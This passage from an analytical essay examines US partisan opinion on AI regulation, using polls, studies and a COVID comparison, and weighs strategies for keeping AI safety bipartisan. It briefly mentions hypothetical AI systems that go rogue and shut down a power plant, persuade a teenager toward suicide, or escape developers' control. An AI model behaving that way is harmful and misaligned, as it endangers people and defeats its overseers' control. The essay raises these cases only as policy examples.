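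The parties were also equally worried about AI in daily life when Pew Research Center asked in June 2025. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that this agreement was new. In 2023, Republicans were about 13 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited. Over the next two years, the share of Republicans who felt this way fell by 9 points and the share of Democrats rose by 5, which closed the gap. If those trends have continued, Democrats are now the more worried party.

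Democrats and Republicans differ more over regulating AI than over how much it concerns them, although at first their views on regulation were converging. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022, before ChatGPT, and about 500 in 2023. Support for government regulation rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16. Officials in the two parties expected similar effects from AI but disagreed more about what to do. Both surveys took place before Biden's order, so they can't show how Republicans reacted to it.

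More recent polls still show plenty of Republican support for regulation. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Large majorities of both parties said they put safety ahead of innovation in an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026, published as *Trump and AI* (2026).

It is easy to choose safety when a poll question mentions no drawback. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Majorities of both parties agreed, though Democrats favoured caution more. The Politico poll made the trade-off more explicit, and Americans split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. The two questions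 differ too much to show that opinion changed between the polls, but they suggest that competition with China is the argument most likely to stop Republicans who worry about AI from supporting policies that would slow it.

Two polls from 2026 are a better, though still shaky, test of change. Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found the parties 5 points apart on whether AI was advancing too quickly. When AP-NORC asked a very similar question in late September, they were about 25 points apart, because only about half of Republicans now said "too fast". Between the two polls, company leaders had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected it. Elite cues would produce this pattern, but the polls came from different organisations with different panels. To be confident that Republicans had moved, we would need the same pollster to repeat the same question.

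| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 | YouGov |
| Safety matters more than innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 | Ortutay and Sanders |
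| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 36% | 54% | 18 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

The partisan gaps are small on questions about AI alone, except for the September question about speed, and large on questions that involve Trump or the government. That 25-point gap is already larger than the 17-point gap in avoiding contact with other people in March 2020. It is smaller than the 32-point gap later that year over being bothered by people without masks, and about half the 51-point gap in confidence in COVID vaccines in January 2026.

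Even on Trump, Republicans are less united than the table implies. In the same poll, 77% of them approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure. Those who were unsure have not yet taken much of a cue from his AI policy.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle it better and 46% thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. By September, Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

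### Opinion and control of the White House

Some of the partisan gap may depend on who is president. Since April 2024, Jones has asked 11 new people every day how much they support further AI development, on a scale from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, the survey had 8,551 respondents. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Republicans' support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

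Jones suggests that people may be more willing to support a powerful new technology when their own party is in power. Other explanations fit the timing. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, had become one of Trump's most visible allies, which may have put Democrats off AI, and Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial. The respondents are paid volunteers from an online platform, and each month's sample is only about 330 people, with fewer in each party. Opposing AI development is also not the same as supporting AI safety, since someone might oppose it over electricity bills or lost jobs.

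In a Pew survey from March 2025, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI. But 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate it, compared with a third of Republicans. Democrats seem to have lost trust mainly in the people who would regulate AI in the United States, rather than in regulation itself, much as they lost trust in the CDC once Trump's appointees were running it. If so, a Democratic president could reverse part of the gap, and Republicans might then become more suspicious of federal AI rules than they are now.

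### Divisions inside the parties

Trump has had trouble getting his own party to support preemption. House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill in May 2025, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was less solid than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator behind the moratorium, voted to remove it just after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the measure, collapsed. Still, 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and Tech Brew describes a populist wing increasingly at odds with the party's Silicon Valley supporters.

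Some Republicans have gone beyond defending state laws. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. A month later they introduced another that would ban AI companions for children. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed an AI Bill of Rights with parental controls on chatbots.

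Democrats are divided too. A column in HeraldNet groups DeSantis with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who wants a moratorium on new data centres, and contrasts them with leading Democrats who hope to attract AI investment to their states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) argues that AI policy has been polarizing between "accelerationists" and "safetyists" rather than between the parties.

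That may not last. In *AIPolitics 18*, Saunders describes an electorate divided between cosmopolitans and populists, a line that runs partly through each party, and places AI across it. But in *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders expects AI to follow the same path as trade and immigration. Both issues once divided the parties internally, then went through sorting, in which people's separate opinions and identities lined up until knowing one predicted the others.

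State politics suggests how AI could become partisan without a dramatic announcement by a leader. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators could cooperate because AI had no established place in party politics. Supporters of a bill could present it as a technical problem in insurance or hiring, bring in academics whom both sides respected, and avoid subjects the parties already fought over. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became attached to issues that one party already owned, and bills moved from mild measures to stricter rules. Only about 2% of the legislators invited to take the survey responded, so the case studies are the stronger evidence.

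### How much of the warning has come true

The 2025 forecast of a pro-regulation left and a pro-AI right describes the White House better than the rest of the country. Trump has sided with faster development, but most Republican voters put safety first, and some of the strictest proposals have come from Republicans. The economic reasoning behind the forecast is also doubtful so far. *The Politics of AI*, a working paper based on Gallup's surveys of workers, confirms that Democrats tend to have jobs more exposed to AI, but they also use it more. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use at work, a difference that education largely explains. Exposure to AI has not yet produced a simple split between left-wing opposition and right-wing support, though a backlash could still come later, since people can resent a tool they use.

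Mason's point about leaders has held up better. The widest gaps in opinion are about Trump and the government, and the gap over the speed of AI appears to have grown after he opposed a slowdown. But AI has polarized far more slowly than COVID did. Democrats and Republicans were acting differently within weeks of the virus's arrival. More than three years after Stern's article, they still largely agree that AI is dangerous and that the government should control it, and disagree mainly about whether to slow it down and whom to trust to control it.

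## The advice on messages, allies and publicity

People who want AI safety laws disagree about how to keep the issue from becoming one party's cause, and some doubt that they should try. Few discuss COVID in any detail, and more draw on climate change, gun control or the ozone layer. The COVID evidence still helps to judge their advice, because much of the advice depends on guesses about how voters respond to messages and messengers.

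### Neutral language and a single cause

Some advice that circulated online among AI safety advocates in 2025 draws on issues that mostly stayed out of party politics, such as aviation safety and the protection of the ozone layer. In those cases, experts and companies helped find solutions early, and the evidence of a problem was hard to dispute. On this view, advocates should describe their concern as a technical problem and appeal to values nearly everyone holds, such as care for future generations. They should avoid language that invites an old argument about socialism and capitalism. They should also persuade companies to report incidents to a shared confidential database, so that both parties start from the same facts.

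The state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied give this advice some support, because their backers kept those bills away from subjects the parties already fought over. But the case studies covered only bills that became law, so they can't show how often this tactic failed.

A stricter version of the advice, from 2026, is that advocates should keep quiet about unrelated politics. If someone says AI could kill everyone but spends much of their time arguing about immigration or the Middle East, listeners may doubt that they mean it. Conservatives may also suspect that AI safety is part of a left-wing package. The argument was about climate activists, but the letter that health professionals signed in June 2020 in support of the George Floyd protests is a close parallel from COVID.

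The main objection is that advocates don't control whether an issue stays neutral. Climate campaigners also talked about protecting children's future, but fossil fuel companies still had good reason to make the cause look left-wing. AI companies that dislike regulation have the same incentive. An AI researcher gives up little by not discussing immigration, but that won't protect a bill that the president attacks. Advocates also disagree about which political issues are unrelated to AI safety. Some of them think the greatest danger from AI is that a few people will use it to seize power, so they would have to drop their main concern if they stopped talking about corporate power.

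### Allies from the other side

Bristow and colleagues put more weight on who speaks. They worry that once people sort into two fixed camps, they easily stereotype each other, and few remain who can explain one camp to the other. They recommend that more people act as "surprising validators", who support a position that others wouldn't expect them to hold. They also suggest that opponents design studies together to test the claims they dispute.

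Some critics reject the idea of a bridge between researchers who stress AI's present harms and those who stress future ones. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen urges people who care about present harms to resist the "AI safety" label, because a consensus built around technical audits could leave companies' demand for personal data unchallenged. Bristow and colleagues report that some such critics would cooperate if those who stress future harms admitted that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. The equivalent objection to a compromise between political parties is that it may leave out whatever one side cared about most.

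In September 2025, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller tried a different way of reaching the other side. He told the National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would ruin things his audience valued: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate. He also called for a halt to superintelligence development and said people should treat the developers as traitors.

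Miller thought the talk went well because it led to good questions and interest from conservative media, but that is weak evidence of persuasion. A speech that wins over national conservatives by attacking immigrants and secular liberals also gives liberals a reason to avoid the cause, and anyone can watch this one online. One reader asked whether Miller really shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he was agnostic and didn't oppose modest genetic selection, but that AI safety advocates had been too dismissive of religion.

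The COVID experiments suggest that joint endorsements work better than separate appeals to each side, since Trump's vaccine endorsement did harm on its own but not when Fauci's name was added. When a Republican and a Democrat present a bill together, neither has to worry about what the other is telling their own voters.

### Experts and their limits

The advice most directly based on COVID is about experts. In the Mercatus Center's May 2023 column *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the pandemic had damaged trust in public health experts, who often had the dominant voice while the United States botched testing, kept schools closed too long and did needless economic damage. In their defence, he noted that they are trained to put safety first and that many now accept the need to weigh trade-offs.

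Cowen argues that knowing how an AI system works is only one kind of expertise. In an excerpt posted as *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), he observed that national security specialists study serious threats for a living, yet few had resigned to warn the world about AI. If he is right, AI researchers should say what a system might do and how sure they are, but claim no special authority on whether society should accept the risk.

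But a warning without a recommendation is easy to ignore, and AI researchers may be the only people who understand a new danger in time. Specialists' silence in early 2023 was poor evidence that the danger was small, since most of them had only just begun to think about it. Experts who spoke up during the pandemic often did some good, as Fauci's vaccine endorsement did in October 2020. Health officials hurt themselves by mixing evidence with other aims, as in the early advice on masks. AI researchers can recommend a policy without repeating that mistake if they separate the forecast from the value judgement and disclose any financial interest in the outcome.

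### Settling the details quietly

Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, would keep some questions away from voters for a while. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that more attention from voters and politicians mostly makes policy unpredictable, although many advocates hope for it because they expect it to produce action. He predicts that once job losses from AI become a campaign issue, voters will blame AI for all kinds of unemployment. Politicians will attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, so the fate of a safety law will depend more on the economy and the mood of the country than on its merits.

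Leicht therefore recommends different approaches for different issues. Some issues will become prominent whatever advocates do, and some policies, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, can't pass without public pressure. In both cases, he advises preparing good proposals before politicians go looking for them. But a safety rule for the most advanced AI needs to be precise, and he thinks a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good. He wants companies and safety groups to compromise on such rules before the issue enters a campaign, and to use their political money to encourage politicians to talk about something else.

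He cites Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's support for AI safety as an example of what goes wrong. He thinks safety advocates helped win their support, but that the result was a badly designed proposal with almost no chance of passing.

Leicht says the democratic objection deeply troubles him, because he is asking the public to have its say later. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. He would give them until at least the next presidential election. This answer works only if they produce something to judge. If Congress passes nothing by 2028, the delay will have helped those who wanted no rules.

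Opponents of regulation can also use quiet lawmaking. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Republican leaders twice tried to put preemption into must-pass bills. Public opposition helped stop them. Leicht accepts that publicity works well for blocking bad laws, since people who agree on nothing else can all vote no, but he claims it works much less well for writing good ones.

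We can learn little about this strategy from COVID, because nobody could have kept a pandemic out of the news. It may be too late to use the strategy for the broad question of slowing AI down, now that company leaders and the president have argued about that question in public. The strategy remains possible for details that few voters will ever follow, such as what an outside audit must include.

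### Taking a side or building a movement

Other advocates think bipartisanship is overrated. They point out that party coalitions pass major laws, while ideas that everyone mildly supports are easy to ignore. A party out of power can still work through state governments, regulators and charities. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate law, passed without any Republican votes, which supports their argument. But in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed or cut short many of its clean energy subsidies, and Trump repealed Biden's AI order even more quickly. A one-party strategy makes most sense for measures that will achieve their purpose before the other party returns to power, or that voters or companies would fight to keep.

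A mass movement need not belong to a party. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs that few outsiders would have understood. The article argues that advocates need people who worry about their jobs, their children or a data centre near their home. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about AI, calls these concerns "side roads" to the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will act on AI one way or another and organised groups will shape what it does.

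Leicht had argued against this in September 2025, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht says that a movement needs simple, lasting demands, while useful AI policy changes as the technology does. A pause at the level of GPT-4, a popular demand in 2023, would have been out of date within a couple of years. More popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, could then take over the movement. Opponents could also dismiss real public concern as the work of paid organisers, and use the movement's most extreme members to discredit moderate experts.

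Events have supported both sides. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with Sherman weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a man who had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer, drawing the opposite lesson from Leicht, argues that angry people need a peaceful organisation to join.

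A movement's choice of partners could also make it partisan without anyone intending it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to churches, unions and town halls, and to movements such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Churches and town halls could bring in Republicans, but if the movement appeared at a No Kings rally, most Republicans would conclude that AI safety is a cause for the other side.

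### A message that mobilizes can still polarize

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which themes might bring people into such a movement. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18. For each set, they asked which message was the most compelling reason to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which was the least. Forced choices measure relative preferences better than ratings do, because respondents can't give every message a high score.

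Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent. Messages about the existential risk of AI wiping out humanity did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In separate focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

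The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them makes people act. A low rank for existential risk also does not mean that voters reject rules against catastrophes. Toscano and Stone found that 69% of voters supported major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% supported them for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide.

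The test also doesn't measure polarization, which a message can worsen even as it mobilizes people. Suppose a message raises support for a safety law from 70% to 85% among Democrats and from 50% to 55% among Republicans. If the parties are equal in size, average support rises from 60% to 70%, and an advocate would call the message a success. But the partisan gap also grows from 20 points to 30. If the new activists are mostly Democrats, Republicans may take their presence as a partisan cue.

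A campaign's theme also affects how easily it becomes partisan. Parents in both parties want to protect children, and many would accept similar rules for chatbots. Workers in both parties fear losing their jobs, but the parties have argued for decades about taxes, welfare and unions, so a campaign about jobs could get drawn into that dispute as soon as it proposes a remedy.

Even a frightening message about jobs may not lead to action. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. The rest read no statement. Everyone could then choose one of three petitions to sign.

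| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene (points) | Change in willingness to sign any petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement changed what people wanted from politicians but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Although 43% said they would sign one, only about 3% of the whole sample went on to do so online. The effects on policy views had disappeared by the time the researchers resurveyed 2,991 participants a couple of months later.

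Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces polarization, because people who read a statement and still chose a petition tended to move towards the balanced one. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured polarization by the popularity of the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not by a partisan gap, and the politician in their study had no party. The COVID experiments suggest that party labels cause much of the partisan gap.

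### Experiments with party labels

To test party cues directly, researchers would describe the same AI rule to everyone and vary only who proposes it, as Flores and colleagues did with pandemic plans. The available studies come close to this design but don't quite match it.

Toscano and Stone, who work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. They told each person about a Republican or Democratic candidate who held one of three positions on AI, with the party and position chosen at random, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Making companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not elsewhere. The results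 suggest that Republican politicians could support some AI rules without losing their voters. They don't show whether Republicans would like a rule less if a Democrat proposed it, because Toscano and Stone asked about support for the candidate, not the rule.

The same survey asked people about quotations without naming the speakers. Of those surveyed, 44% agreed with a passage by Josh Hawley saying that AI works against the working man, and 35% agreed with one by David Sacks saying that the country should clear away red tape for AI companies. This is a good way to test an argument, but voters in a real campaign know who is speaking.

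*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates and asked, among other things, whether governments should halt the development of powerful AI for now. Because it presented the parties as users of AI, the experiment can't show what happens when one of them proposes the halt. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany were more in favor of moderating what AI systems produce than other parties' supporters were. This matches what those parties' leaders say, but people may have chosen a party whose views they already shared, rather than adopted its leaders' views.

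A newer trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, is registered to run from August to November 2026. Some participants would think about their economic identity before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The results could help show whether talking about AI in terms of class produces different loyalties from talking about it in cultural terms, although the trial still wouldn't test the effect of a politician's endorsement.

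### An illustration: reporting serious incidents

The table uses invented examples to show how supporters of each strategy might present a hypothetical bill, and what could go wrong. The bill would require AI developers to tell the government within days when one of their systems causes serious harm or escapes their control.

| Strategy | How its supporters might present the bill | How it could fail |
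|---|---|---|
| Neutral framing | As a technical reporting system, like those in aviation | Opponents call it red tape that helps China, and the debate moves to China |
| Cross-party validators | A Republican and a Democrat introduce it together | The president attacks it and the Republican withdraws |
| Expert restraint | Researchers explain what reports would reveal and leave the rest to Congress | Congress defines "serious" so narrowly that companies rarely have to report |
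| Low salience | Companies and safety groups agree on the wording and add it to a larger bill | Companies weaken it in private, or a leak makes it look like a favour to them |
| One-party coalition | Democrats promise it as a check on billionaires and pass it when they can | Republicans repeal it when they return to power |
| Mass movement | Parents and workers demand to know what companies are hiding | The final bill covers chatbots and layoffs but leaves out loss of control inside the labs |

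Advocates could combine several of these approaches. For example, they could settle the definition of an incident quietly with engineers, then ask a senator from each party to introduce the bill. Researchers could testify about past incidents without calling for a wider slowdown. Advocates would find it harder to negotiate quietly with companies while leading a public campaign against them, though even Leicht thinks the threat of a populist backlash gives companies a reason to compromise early.
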